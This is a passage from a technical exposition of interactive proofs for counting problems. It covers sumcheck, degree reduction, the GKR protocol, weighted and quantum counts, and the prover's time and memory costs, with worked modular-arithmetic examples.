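The additional variables increase the number of terms in the sum from 2^n to 2^(n+S). Sumcheck can process the variables in any order, and the prover avoids most of the extra work by opening the gate variables first, from the output back towards the inputs. In each of these rounds, the gates nearer the inputs still have 0/1 values determined by the input, so each input contributes at most one nonzero term. In the running example, the first round opens b. The five inputs with output 1 contribute X·X each and the other three contribute X(1 − X) each, so the round polynomial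 is 2X² + 3X, which equals 0 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1.

### Lowering the degree after every gate

The second method keeps the original n variables. It comes from Alexander Shen's 1992 simplified proof of IP = PSPACE, which the lecture notes *IP, PH, and PSPACE* follow. In that proof, each "for all x" condition can double the degree, because its arithmetic version multiplies the polynomial with x = 0 by the polynomial with x = 1. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, calculates that n such conditions applied to a formula with m clauses of three literals each can produce a degree of 2^n · 3m. Instead of rewriting the formula as Shamir had, Shen added rounds to the protocol.

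These rounds use the fact that x² = x if x is 0 or 1. Replacing every power of x with x therefore preserves the polynomial's values on 0/1 inputs, though it changes them elsewhere. If p(X) is the polynomial with every variable except x fixed, the reduced version is (1 − X)p(0) + Xp(1), the straight line through the values at 0 and 1.

Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, apply the idea to circuits with reused gates. They insert a reduction for each variable after every AND and OR gate. A gate multiplies two polynomials of degree at most 1 in each variable, so the degree rises to at most 2 before the reductions bring it back to at most 1. At the output, the fully reduced polynomial is the multilinear extension of the circuit. Its value at (1/2, ..., 1/2) gives the count, so the protocol needs no sum. The prover states this value, and the two parties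 work back from the output to the inputs.

At every stage, the prover has claimed that some polynomial in the circuit takes the value k at some point. What happens next depends on where the polynomial comes from:

- **An AND or OR gate.** The prover states the values of the gate's two inputs at the same point. The verifier checks that the gate rule gives k. If k is false, at least one of the two new values must be false too.
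- **A NOT gate.** The verifier replaces k by 1 − k, and the prover sends nothing.
- **A reduction in the variable x.** The prover sends p(X), the polynomial before the reduction, with x left open. If s is the current value of x, the verifier checks that (1 − s)p(0) + sp(1) = k. It then picks a random r as the new value of x, and the prover has to defend the value p(r).
- **A gate with several uses.** The prover has by then made several claims about the same polynomial at different points. The points are merged one variable at a time. For each claim the prover sends the polynomial with that variable open, the verifier checks the old values, and then it picks one random value for all the claims. Once the points coincide, the claimed values must agree.
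- **An input variable.** The verifier knows the point, so it checks the value itself.

The parity of two bits, (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2), illustrates a reduction. The count is 2 out of 4, so the prover claims the value 1/2, which is 51 modulo 101, at the point (51, 51). To undo the reduction in x1, the prover sends a polynomial, which in this case is the constant 51. Its values at 0 and 1 average 51, as required. If the verifier picks 7 for x1, the prover undoes the reduction in x2 by sending 42X² − 55X + 7. This equals 7 at 0 and −6 at 1, and the average is again 1/2. If the verifier then picks 10 for x2, the polynomial equals 3,657, which is 21 modulo 101. The prover states that the inputs of the last AND gate have the values 48 and 32 at (7, 10). Their product, 1,536, is also 21 modulo 101. The verifier can confirm both input values from the gate rules, since 7 + 10 − 70 = −53 is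 48 modulo 101, and 1 − 70 = −69 is 32.

At the value 1/2, the reduction check is p(0) + p(1) = 2k, which matches the check in an ordinary sumcheck round up to a factor of 2. Soundness follows as it does for sumcheck. Since the polynomials have degree at most 2, each challenge replaces a false value with a true one with probability at most 2/p. Couillard and colleagues count at most 2n challenges for every gate and input of the circuit, so the soundness error is at most 4n/p times the number of gates and inputs.

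The error and the messages no longer depend on the depth, but each gate can require n reductions and n merging steps. The protocol therefore takes up to about 2nS rounds, and the prover sends up to about 7nS field elements.

### Checking a whole layer at once

The GKR protocol handles all the gates of a layer together. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum wanted interactive proofs for feasible computations, and they describe the protocol in *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper. Earlier protocols translated the entire computation into a single algebraic expression, and their honest provers needed more than polynomial time even for easy problems. In GKR, the honest prover's time is polynomial in the size of the circuit, while the length of the messages grows with the depth and only polylogarithmically with the size.

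The gates are arranged in layers, and each gate takes its inputs from the layer below. Take two neighbouring layers, and label the gates of each layer with strings of k bits. Let V be the multilinear extension of the function that maps a label in the upper layer to the value of that gate, and let W be the same for the lower layer. Two further polynomials describe the wiring. On 0/1 labels, add(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z is an addition gate with inputs b and c, and 0 otherwise, and mult(z, b, c) does the same for multiplication gates. Both are multilinear extensions too. Then

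V(z) = Σ [add(z, b, c)·(W(b) + W(c)) + mult(z, b, c)·W(b)·W(c)],

where the sum runs over all 0/1 labels b and c.

If z is a 0/1 label, only the term for the gate's actual inputs remains, so the right side equals the value of gate z. Both sides have degree at most 1 in each coordinate of z. Since the multilinear extension is unique, they are equal for every z with coordinates in the field. For a logic circuit, the equation can use logic gates, such as an OR gate with value W(b) + W(c) − W(b)W(c).

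The protocol begins with a claimed value of V at some point z and turns it into a claimed value of W at one point:

1. The prover and the verifier run sumcheck on the right side of the equation. There are 2k variables, with degree at most 2 in each.
2. Sumcheck ends at a random point (b*, c*). The verifier evaluates add and mult there by itself. It cannot compute W(b*) and W(c*), so it asks the prover for both values and uses them in the final check.
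3. To combine the two claims, the prover sends a polynomial q(t) of degree at most k, which should equal W along the line that passes through b* at t = 0 and c* at t = 1. The verifier checks q(0) and q(1) against the values from step 2.
4. The verifier picks a random t. The prover must now defend q(t) as the value of W at that point of the line, and the protocol moves down one layer.

At the bottom, W is the multilinear extension of the circuit's inputs, which the verifier evaluates without help.

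Checking the multilinear extension at a random point catches errors much more reliably than checking a random gate in each layer. If one gate in a layer of a million is wrong, checking a random gate finds it with probability one in a million. But changing one gate's value changes the extension at almost every point. A million gates need 20-bit labels, so the true and false extensions agree at a random point with probability at most 20/p.

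### Counting with 2^n copies of the circuit

To count with GKR, we apply it to a huge circuit made of one copy of the original circuit for each of the 2^n inputs, with a tree of adders on top that sums the copies' outputs. The output of this huge circuit is the count. It has about 2^n · S gates, and its bottom layer has n · 2^n bits, so the verifier doesn't have time to read even the input. The verifier can still carry out its part of the protocol because the circuit is so repetitive.

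In the tree, the top adder adds the totals for inputs with x1 = 0 and inputs with x1 = 1. The layer below splits each total by x2, and so on. The layer equation for an adder layer is V(z) = W(z, 0) + W(z, 1), so it needs no separate sumcheck. The prover sends the degree-1 polynomial W(z, X), and the verifier checks it and replies with a challenge, exactly as in a round of sumcheck on the circuit's multilinear extension. For the running example, these rounds are the same as in the honest run above.

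After n layers of adders, the prover has claimed a value for the multilinear extension of the circuit at a random point. For a larger circuit, the verifier cannot check this value directly, so the protocol continues down through the copies. (The tree is in fact dispensable. The value at (1/2, ..., 1/2) already determines the count, so the prover could state that value and start with the copies.)

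A gate in the copies has a label with two parts, y for the copy, which is also the input that the copy receives, and b for the gate's place within the copy. Wires never run between copies, so the layer equation needs only one y:

V(u, z) = Σ eq(u, y)·[add(z, b, c)·(W(y, b) + W(y, c)) + mult(z, b, c)·W(y, b)·W(y, c)].

Here the sum runs over all 0/1 values of y, b and c. The polynomial eq(u, y) is the product of the n factors ujyj + (1 − uj)(1 − yj). When u and y are 0/1 strings, it is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. The sum over y is necessary because multiplying extensions can raise the degree. For example, if both inputs of an AND gate are x1, the product of their extensions at x1 = 7 is 49, but the extension of the gate's output is x1, which is 7. The sum over y lowers the degree in all the variables for all the gates of the layer at once, while Shen's reductions handle one variable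 and one gate at a time.

In this form, add and mult describe the wiring of a single copy. To evaluate them at a random point, the verifier goes through the gates of one copy, which takes about S steps for all layers together. The factor eq(u, y) takes about n more steps per layer. So the verifier reads the circuit once rather than once for each of the 2^n copies.

The input layer is just as regular. Its entry for copy y and input j is the bit yj, so its multilinear extension is a sum of n terms, each of which is yj times a polynomial that is 1 at the label of j and 0 at all other labels. If the three inputs of the running example have the labels 00, 01 and 10, the extension at the label (u1, u2) is

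(1 − u1)(1 − u2)y1 + (1 − u1)u2y2 + u1(1 − u2)y3.

For 100 inputs, the bottom layer would contain 100 · 2^100 bits, but the formula has only 100 terms.

This is a special case of a result by Goldwasser and colleagues. In their main theorem, the verifier's time is proportional to the input length times a factor polynomial in the circuit's depth and the logarithm of its size. If the verifier can obtain values of the input's low-degree extension another way, only the second factor remains. For a count, the formula above supplies those values.

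The theorem also requires the circuit's wiring to have a short description, meaning that a machine with very little memory could print the whole circuit. The verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials of some such circuits directly. For the rest, it asks the prover for the values, which the prover justifies with another run of the protocol. The protocol can also handle circuits with no short description if the verifier does some work in advance. The points at which it needs the wiring polynomials depend only on its own random choices, so it can make those choices and go through the circuit before the conversation starts, as long as it keeps each choice secret until it is due. When counting, the verifier needs these methods only if even a single copy of the circuit is too large to read.

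### Shallow circuits and deep circuits

The table compares the costs for a circuit with n inputs, S gates and depth D, where each gate in a layer has a k-bit label. It also includes the direct translation, which is safe only for formulas and very shallow circuits. The figures for the prover's messages are upper bounds, and the verifier's time is given up to a constant factor.

| Method | Rounds | Field elements from the prover | Verifier's time |
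|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation of a formula | n | n + S + 1 | n + S |
| Tseitin encoding | n + S | n + 4S + 1 | n + S |
| Degree reduction | about 2nS | about 7nS | nS |
| GKR on 2^n copies | n + D(n + 2k + 1) | 2n + D(4n + 7k + 1) | S + D(n + k) |

With the Tseitin encoding, a circuit with 20 inputs and 10,000 gates needs 10,020 rounds, and the prover sends up to 320 kilobytes. Degree reduction can take 400,000 rounds and 11 megabytes. These numbers don't depend on the circuit's depth. The sizes assume a prime just below 2^61, so that each field element takes 8 bytes.

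GKR's round count and message length depend heavily on the circuit's shape. If the 10,000 gates form 20 layers of 500, there are 800 rounds, and the prover sends about 23 kilobytes. If they form 1,000 layers of 10, there are about 29,000 rounds and the prover sends 870 kilobytes, both more than with the Tseitin encoding. The two message lengths are equal at roughly n + 2k gates per layer, so GKR is better suited to shallow, wide circuits and the Tseitin encoding to deep, narrow ones.

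The comparison slightly favors GKR because it assumes that the circuit is already layered. A wire that skips layers needs an extra gate in each layer it crosses to pass its value along. Goldwasser and colleagues note that any circuit can be layered without becoming deeper, but that its size may grow to as much as the square of the original. Long wires add the most gates in deep circuits, where GKR is already at a disadvantage.

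Degree reduction never uses less communication than the Tseitin encoding, and it can use up to about 2n times as much. Its advantage is that every polynomial in the protocol stays close to the Boolean function of an actual gate, in the original n variables. If those functions have compact descriptions, the prover may be able to compute its messages from those descriptions without going through all 2^n inputs.

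## Which output probabilities can be written as such a sum?

So far all 2^n inputs have been equally likely, so the output probability has been a plain count divided by 2^n. Other distributions need a weight on each term of the sum. Sumcheck allows this because it works for any low-degree polynomial, whatever its values on 0/1 inputs.

### Biased and correlated bits

Suppose that in the running example, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, the third bit is 1 with probability 3/4 and the other two bits are fair. Each input with x3 = 1 then gets weight 3, and each input with x3 = 0 gets weight 1. The weight is the polynomial 1 + 2x3, so the two parties run sumcheck on (1 + 2x3)(x1x2 + x3 − x1x2x3). The four inputs with x3 = 1 contribute 12 and the input (1, 1, 0) contributes 1, so the sum is 13. All eight weights add up to 16, so the output probability is 13/16.

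In general, if xj is 1 with probability kj/mj, its weight is kj when xj is 1 and mj − kj when xj is 0. The denominator is the product of all the mj, and the modulus must exceed it. For 100 bits whose probabilities are whole percentages, the product is 10^200, so the modulus requires eleven primes near 2^61, whereas two were enough for the plain count.

Multiplying by the weights raises the degree by one in each biased variable. To avoid this, the prover can leave the open variable's weight out of the round polynomial, and the verifier can multiply the values at 0 and 1 by their weights before adding them. With the challenges 7, 10 and 4 from the earlier run, the prover sends X + 6, then 7X + 3, then the same 70 − 69X as before. In the last round, the verifier checks that 1 · 70 + 3 · 1 equals 73, the value of 7X + 3 at 10. The final evaluation of g does not change, and the soundness error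 is still at most nd/p.

The multilinear extension gives the same answer directly, since its value at (1/2, 1/2, 3/4) is 1/4 + 3/4 − 3/16 = 13/16. Degree reduction and GKR certify values of this extension, so they can handle independent biased bits by starting at the point whose coordinates are the probabilities that each bit is 1.

For correlated bits, the weight can be a small table over several variables. If x1 and x2 are each fair but agree with probability 3/4, the table assigns weight 3 to equal values and 1 to different values. Its polynomial is 3 − 2x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2. If x3 is again fair, the weighted sum is 11 and the output probability is 11/16.

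Sums of this type are common. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) describes weighted model counting, which sums the weights of satisfying assignments, as a dominant computational framework for probabilistic reasoning. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses sumcheck on products of such tables to test language models as provers. Its sums have at least 2^288 terms. No variable appears in more than five tables, so the degree is at most 5, and the soundness error is below 2^−50. The protocol works modulo the single prime 2^61 − 1, which is too small to establish the exact sum.

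### Sampler circuits

Another approach keeps the sum unweighted and changes the circuit by adding a sampler, a circuit that turns fair random bits into inputs with the desired distribution. In the running example, x3 can be replaced with r1 OR r2, which is 1 with probability 3/4 if r1 and r2 are fair. The resulting circuit, (x1 AND x2) OR (r1 OR r2), outputs 1 on 13 of its 16 inputs.

*A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Rabe and Seshia, 2019) builds such circuits by comparing a binary number made of m fair bits with a threshold k. The number is below k with probability k/2^m. The comparison needs only a chain of AND and OR gates that uses each bit once, so its polynomial has degree 1 in each bit. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) uses the same idea to convert weighted counting problems into unweighted ones in linear time.

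For independent bits, weights require fewer sumcheck rounds than a sampler. With 100 bits whose probabilities are multiples of 1/128, the sampler needs 700 fair bits, so sumcheck takes 700 rounds instead of the 100 needed with weights. Samplers are more useful if the distribution has no simple formula but a program can generate it from coin flips. They also produce correlations easily, because several inputs can depend on the same random bit. If one fair bit supplies both x1 and x2, the output probability in the running example rises from 5/8 to 3/4.

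The random bits can also drive a process with many steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues consider a sailor who starts in the middle of a pier of 11 planks. At each step the sailor moves forward with probability 1/3, moves back with probability 1/6, or stays put, and the middle plank breaks if the sailor visits it more than three times. The probability that the plank breaks within ten steps can be found by counting, using ten copies of a circuit for one step joined to a circuit that tracks the visits. It is 25,398,396/6^10, or about 0.42.

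### Domains of any size

A sampler with m fair bits can produce only multiples of 1/2^m, so it cannot produce the sailor's 1/3 and 1/6 exactly. To get such probabilities, we can use more bit strings than there are inputs and exclude the surplus. For a domain of M equally likely inputs, we number the inputs from 0 to M − 1 in binary and combine the circuit with the test "x is below M" through an AND gate. The output probability is the new circuit's count divided by M.

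In the running example, let x1x2x3 be a binary number chosen uniformly from 0 to 5. The test for a number below 6 is NOT (x1 AND x2). The original circuit outputs 1 on 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the test removes 6 and 7. The count is 3, so the output probability is 3/6.

A variable can also take more than two values. The theorem that Garvía Bosshard and colleagues checked by machine covers sums in which each variable runs over any finite set H of field elements. In each round, the verifier adds up the round polynomial's values over all of H. With H = {0, 1, ..., 5}, one round covers a die roll, but a polynomial that matches arbitrary values at six points can have degree 5, and for a variable with 256 values the degree can reach 255.

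### Conditional probabilities and expected values

The probability of an event A given a condition B is the number of inputs that satisfy both, divided by the number that satisfy B, so the prover certifies two counts. In the running example with fair bits, the output is 1 on five inputs, and four of them have x3 = 1, so the probability that x3 = 1 given an output of 1 is 4/5. If the prover states a false ratio, at least one of the counts is false. The overall soundness error is therefore at most the larger of the two individual errors.

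The verifier does the same amount of work however rare the condition B is, but it must check that the count for B is not zero. By contrast, if B holds on one input in a trillion, someone estimating the probability by sampling must draw about a trillion inputs to find one that satisfies B. The same method applies to weight tables whose total is unknown, since a second sumcheck can certify the total.

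Expected values need one count for each output bit. If a circuit's output is an integer Y with bits y0, y1, y2 and so on, and ci is the number of inputs with yi = 1, the expected value of Y is

(c0 + 2c1 + 4c2 + ...)/2^n.

For example, let Y be the number of ones among three fair bits. In binary, the last bit of Y is the parity of the three bits and the first is their majority. Each is 1 on four of the eight inputs, so the expected value of Y is (4 + 2 · 4)/8 = 3/2. A single sumcheck can certify the whole numerator if the parties combine the polynomials for the bits of Y with coefficients 1, 2, 4 and so on.

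The variance also requires the expected value of Y², which depends on how often pairs of bits are both 1. The two bits are both 1 only on the input 111, so the expected value of Y² is (4 + 4 · 4 + 4 · 1)/8 = 3, and the variance is 3 − 9/4 = 3/4.

Weights and outputs may be negative. *Solving Restricted Versions of #SAT Faster than 2^m* (2026) allows negative integers in its definition of a weighted count. A total of −t appears modulo p as p − t, so p must exceed the number of possible totals, including the negative ones.

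### Quantum circuits

Sums for quantum circuits need negative terms. The state of n quantum bits, or qubits, assigns a number called an amplitude to each of the 2^n bit strings. The probability of measuring a string is the squared absolute value of its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative, so the contributions from different ways of reaching the same string can cancel.

Dawson, Haselgrove and colleagues, in *Quantum computing and polynomial equations over the finite field Z_2*, build circuits from Toffoli and Hadamard gates, which together are enough for any quantum computation. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. A Hadamard gate can turn its input into either 0 or 1, so its output acts as a free bit. A circuit with h Hadamard gates therefore has 2^h paths through it. Each path contributes 1/√(2^h) to the amplitude of the string where it ends, with a minus sign if an odd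 number of Hadamard gates along it have 1 as both input and output. The amplitude of a string is therefore the number of positive paths that end there minus the number of negative ones, divided by √(2^h).

A single qubit that starts at 0 and passes through two Hadamard gates has four paths. Two end at 0, both with positive sign, so the amplitude of 0 is 2/√4 = 1. The other two end at 1 with opposite signs and cancel, so the amplitude of 1 is 0. A measurement always returns 0, although half the paths end at 1.

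The acceptance probability is the sum of the squared amplitudes of all strings that count as "yes". Squaring a sum over paths gives a sum over pairs of paths, so

acceptance probability = (E − O)/2^h,

where E is the number of pairs with equal signs that end at the same accepting string, and O is the number of such pairs with opposite signs. Ordinary circuits can recognise both types of pair, so E and O are counts over 2h bits. One sumcheck with signed terms can certify E − O directly. To keep the degree low, Dawson and colleagues insert two Hadamard gates, which cancel each other, where a Toffoli gate would otherwise lead to long formulas. This introduces new variables, much like the Tseitin encoding.

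The exact form depends on the gates. For a different model of quantum computer, Fortnow and Rogers write the probability as a difference of two counts divided by a power of 5 in *Complexity limitations on quantum computation*. If the amplitudes are arbitrary algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients), a single difference may not be enough. *Determining Acceptance Possibility for a Quantum Computation is Hard for the Polynomial Hierarchy* expresses each amplitude using several differences of counts and one fixed algebraic number.

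### A protocol that removes gates instead of variables

*A Quantum inspired proof of P^#P ⊆ IP* (Aharonov and Green, 2017) gives another way to certify these quantities. Both parties in the protocol are classical, but the calculation it checks has the form of a quantum circuit.

A circuit on n qubits corresponds to a matrix with 2^n rows and columns, and the top left entry is the amplitude for starting and ending with all zeros. Aharonov and Green set every row except the first to zero. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, then equals this amplitude. The prover claims a value C for the trace, and the protocol works through the gates, each of which acts on at most three qubits:

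1. The prover sends an 8 × 8 matrix that summarises the large matrix on the first gate's three qubits. The verifier checks that the trace of this summary is C.
2. The verifier replaces the gate with three random operations, one on each qubit. It can calculate the trace of the altered large matrix from the summary alone.
3. The prover sends a summary of the altered matrix for the next gate's qubits. The verifier checks its trace against the value from step 2, and then replaces that gate in the same way.
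4. Once no original gates are left, the trace is a product of n numbers, one for each qubit, which the verifier computes itself.

If C is false, the prover must send a false summary. With exact real numbers, the random operations carry any error in a summary into the next trace with probability 1, so the prover never returns to a true claim.

The structure resembles that of sumcheck, except that the last step here is still a sum of exponentially many terms rather than a single value of the polynomial. This sum is easy to compute only because it factors into one part per qubit.

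The more important difference is that real numbers have to be rounded. In a finite field a value is either right or wrong, but here a cheating prover can spread its error evenly along the diagonal, which shrinks it by a constant factor in every round. The verifier's tolerance must therefore be smaller than any error that could remain at the end. With Aharonov and Green's parameters, a circuit of 100 gates on 20 qubits requires nearly 4,000 decimal places.

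A counting problem must first be turned into a series of questions about whether a count reaches some threshold. Each question then becomes a conditional probability in a quantum circuit, which is a ratio of two traces. Sumcheck is far simpler for certifying a classical count.

Aharonov and Green instead aimed to let a classical verifier check a quantum computer. But in both protocols the honest prover must solve counting problems that are probably too hard for quantum computers. A quantum computer can estimate its acceptance probability through repeated runs, but these estimates are much too rough for the tolerance above. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2026) notes that no known protocol covers all efficient quantum computations with a classical verifier, a single efficient quantum prover and no unproven assumptions. Protocols do exist if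 the verifier can handle a few qubits, or if we assume that a certain cryptographic problem is hard for quantum computers.

### When one count is not enough

Some quantities that look similar do not reduce to a single sum of this kind. One example is the total variation distance between two samplers. If they produce the string z with probabilities P(z) and Q(z), the distance is half the sum of |P(z) − Q(z)| over all strings z.

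If the verifier can compute P(z) and Q(z) for any given z, the distance is a scaled count. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues prove this for strings of independent bits in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (2024). They choose an integer M that makes M · |P(z) − Q(z)| an integer for every z, then count the pairs (z, k) where k is a positive integer no larger than M · |P(z) − Q(z)|. The distance is the number of pairs divided by 2M. For three fair bits and the biased bits of the running example, M = 16 works. Each of the eight strings contributes one pair, so the distance is 8/32 = 1/4.

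For general sampler circuits, P(z) is itself found by counting the settings of the random bits that produce z. The absolute value in the distance must be taken after this inner count, so the verifier cannot evaluate even one term of the outer sum. Computing the distance is unlikely to reduce to a single count. For an integer a, the expression |a + 1| + |a − 1| − 2|a| equals 2 if a = 0 and 0 otherwise. Exact distances between slightly altered samplers could therefore be used to compute how many strings the original samplers produce with equal probability, and checking even one such string requires comparing two counts.

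Squared differences are easier to handle than absolute differences. The sum of P(z)² is the probability that two independent runs of the first sampler produce the same string, which can be computed by counting pairs of runs. Expanding (P(z) − Q(z))² gives three terms of this kind, so sumcheck can certify the sum of the squared differences.

The total variation distance still has an interactive proof, because a machine can compute it in polynomial space by going through the strings one at a time, and IP = PSPACE gives every such problem an interactive proof. If the verifier only needs evidence that the distance is large, it can use the test for non-isomorphic graphs, with strings from the two samplers in place of shuffled graphs. If the distance is δ, the best possible prover identifies which sampler produced a string with probability (1 + δ)/2, so a high success rate over many rounds is statistical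 evidence of a large distance.

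## How much work must the prover do?

The verifier has little to do because the prover does an enormous amount. In round i the prover has to find a polynomial of degree at most d, which its values at d + 1 points determine. Each value is a sum over all 0/1 settings of the n − i variables that are still to come, so it takes 2^(n−i) evaluations of g. As Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, points out, the number of terms halves from one round to the next. Over all n rounds there are 2^n − 1 terms for each of the d + 1 points. If the prover evaluates g gate by gate, each evaluation takes about S operations, and the total is about

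(d + 1) · S · 2^n operations.

In the running example, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, the three rounds have 4, 2 and 1 terms, each evaluated at two points, for a total of 14 evaluations. Just counting would take eight, one for each input. In general, the prover does about d + 1 times as much work as counting by trying every input, and half of it falls in the first round. From the second round on, the prover can skip one of the d + 1 points, because the values at 0 and 1 must add up to a number it already knows.

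For a circuit with 40 inputs, 10,000 gates and d = 3, the prover performs about 4.4 × 10^16 operations. The verifier performs about 10,000 for the final evaluation and a few hundred for the round checks. The prover sends 160 field elements, or 1,280 bytes if each takes 8 bytes. One more input bit doubles the prover's work and adds 32 bytes to its messages.

### Running times

The table below is for a circuit of 10,000 gates and a machine that performs a billion gate operations per second. The times leave out the factor d + 1, so with d = 3 they would be four times as long.

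| Input bits | Time for S · 2^n operations | Time on a machine 1,000 times as fast | Prover's messages (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 640 bytes |
| 30 | 3 hours | 11 seconds | 960 bytes |
| 40 | 127 days | 3 hours | 1,280 bytes |
| 50 | 357 years | 130 days | 1,600 bytes |

A thousandfold speedup lets the prover handle about ten more input bits in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024. Running a thousand machines in parallel gives the same gain, and this is easy to arrange because each machine can add up its own share of the terms.

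These times apply to formulas and to circuits similar enough to formulas that d stays small. Other circuits need one of the methods described earlier, and the prover can then be far slower if it recomputes everything in each round. The Tseitin encoding, for example, adds a round for every gate, and every input contributes a term in each of these rounds. A prover that stores nothing between rounds has to run the whole circuit on every input each time, which takes about S² · 2^n operations. For 10,000 gates, that turns the 3 hours at n = 30 into more than three years. To avoid this, the prover has to reuse work from one round in the next.

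### Halving a table

The standard way to reuse work starts from a table of the circuit's outputs on all 2^n inputs. For the running example, with the inputs in order from 000 to 111, the table is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first half has x1 = 0 and the second half has x1 = 1, so the two halves sum to the first round polynomial's values at 0 and 1.

When the challenge r arrives, the prover combines each entry a of the first half with the matching entry b of the second half, and replaces the pair with a + r(b − a). This is the value at r of the straight line that passes through a at 0 and b at 1. The new table is half as long and contains the values of the multilinear extension with x1 = r. With the challenges 7, 10 and 4 from the honest run modulo 101, the tables are:

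| Stage | Table | Sum of first half | Sum of second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After challenge 7 | 0, 1, 7, 1 | 1 | 8 |
| After challenge 10 | 70, 1 | 70 | 1 |
| After challenge 4 | 97 | | |

These are the same values as before, but the prover ran the circuit only eight times and then did seven multiplications. In general, the prover runs the circuit once on every input, which takes S · 2^n operations, and then does 2^n − 1 multiplications across all rounds.

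*A Time-Space Tradeoff for the Sumcheck Prover* (Chiesa, Fedele and colleagues, 2024) credits this algorithm to a 2013 paper by Victor Vu, Srinath Setty, Andrew Blumberg and Michael Walfish. Thaler traces the idea of reusing work to an earlier analysis he wrote with Graham Cormode and Ke Yi.

The method works directly only for multilinear polynomials, because two points determine only a line. If g is a product of d multilinear polynomials, the prover keeps a separate table for each factor. In every round it evaluates the line through each pair of entries at the points it needs, multiplies the factors' values at each point, and adds the products. It then halves all d tables. In *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)*, Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) count d² · 2^(n−i) multiplications in round i, of which d(d − 1) · 2^(n−i) are for the products and d · 2^(n−i) are for the halving.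 The total over all n rounds is d²(2^n − 1), so a product of three factors takes about nine multiplications per input.

Products of this kind appear in the layer equation of the GKR protocol, which matters for circuits whose reused gates make the direct translation useless. Thaler applies the method to many independent copies of one circuit, the arrangement GKR uses for counting. His example is counting the people in a database who have some property. For B copies of a circuit with S gates, the prover's time falls from the order of B · S · log(BS) to B · S · log S. With 2^40 copies of a 10,000-gate circuit, the logarithm drops from about 53 to about 13. Later papers, listed by Dao and colleagues, make the GKR prover's time linear in the size of the circuit. Certifying a count for a layered circuit of any depth therefore takes a constant multiple of the S · 2^n operations needed to find it.

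For a formula of low degree, the table saves much less time, since the direct method takes at most d + 1 times as long as plain counting. The direct method also needs almost no memory.

### Trading time for memory

With 8 bytes per entry, a table for 30 input bits takes 8.6 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop. A table for 40 bits takes 8.8 TB, and one for 50 bits takes 9,000 TB. A product of d polynomials needs d such tables.

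At the other extreme, an algorithm by Cormode, Thaler and Yi lets the prover store only about n field elements. In every round, the prover goes through all 2^n original values again, multiplies each by a weight computed from the challenges so far, and adds up the results. The work no longer shrinks from round to round, so the total number of multiplications grows to about n · 2^n.

For a single multilinear polynomial, Chiesa and colleagues found a method that trades time for memory. They divide the n rounds into k stages. When a stage begins, the variables from earlier stages are already fixed to their challenges, and those from later stages only have to be summed over 0 and 1. One pass over the 2^n values can therefore build a table with one entry for each setting of the current stage's variables. With n = 30 and two stages, this table has 32,768 entries instead of about a billion. The time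 grows in proportion to k, while the memory falls to the order of 2^(n/k).

They measured the three approaches with 30 variables and a 128-bit field:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Halving one large table | 81.8 seconds | 20,971 MiB |
| Two stages | 87.0 seconds | 2 MiB |
| A full pass in every round | 1,464 seconds | 0.1 MiB |

Two stages reduce the memory by a factor of about 10,000 and take only 6% longer.

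In these experiments the prover was given the values as a stream. For a count, it has to compute them by running the circuit, and with two stages it would have to run the circuit on every input twice. It can avoid the second run by storing each output as a single bit, which takes 134 MB for 30 input bits and 137 GB for 40. So even at n = 40, the main obstacle in the rounds that sum the circuit's outputs is the 127 days it takes to run the circuit, rather than memory.

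The later rounds of GKR are more demanding because they involve the values of all the gates. A layer of 500 gates in 2^30 copies has about 5 × 10^11 values, which take 67 GB as bits and 4.3 TB as 8-byte field elements. These rounds also involve products, which make it harder to save memory. The prover can't sum each factor separately over the later variables, because a sum of products is not the product of the sums.

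In *Time-Space Trade-Offs for Sumcheck*, Baweja, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for products that used up to 120 times less memory than table halving and took less than twice as long. For N = 2^n terms and space of order N^(1/k), it runs in time of order N(log log N + k). They also show that, for a single multilinear polynomial, no non-adaptive prover can achieve a better trade-off than the stages do. Every known sumcheck prover is non-adaptive. For products, they prove that "natural" provers using much less than √N space cannot avoid the log log N factor if a certain problem about multiplying polynomials is hard.

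### Keeping the numbers small

The outputs in the first table are single bits, but after one challenge almost every entry is a full-sized field element, which makes arithmetic much slower. On a laptop, Dao and colleagues measured 10.5 nanoseconds to multiply two elements of a 256-bit field and 0.36 nanoseconds to multiply two machine-sized integers.

The early rounds account for most of the prover's work, so it helps to keep the challenges out of them. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Bagad, Dao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to do this, and the 2026 paper extends it. The prover leaves the first v variables open and sums over the rest at once. The result is a polynomial in v variables, which the prover stores as values at small integer points. It can then answer the first v rounds from these values without returning to the full table.

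In the running example with v = 2, summing over x3 gives x1x2 + 1. The prover finds this polynomial from its values 1, 1, 1 and 2 at the four 0/1 settings of x1 and x2. Adding its values at x2 = 0 and x2 = 1 gives the first round polynomial, X + 2. Setting x1 to the challenge 7 gives the second round polynomial, 7X + 1. The sum over x3 does not depend on the challenge. In a real case, that sum would run over billions of settings.

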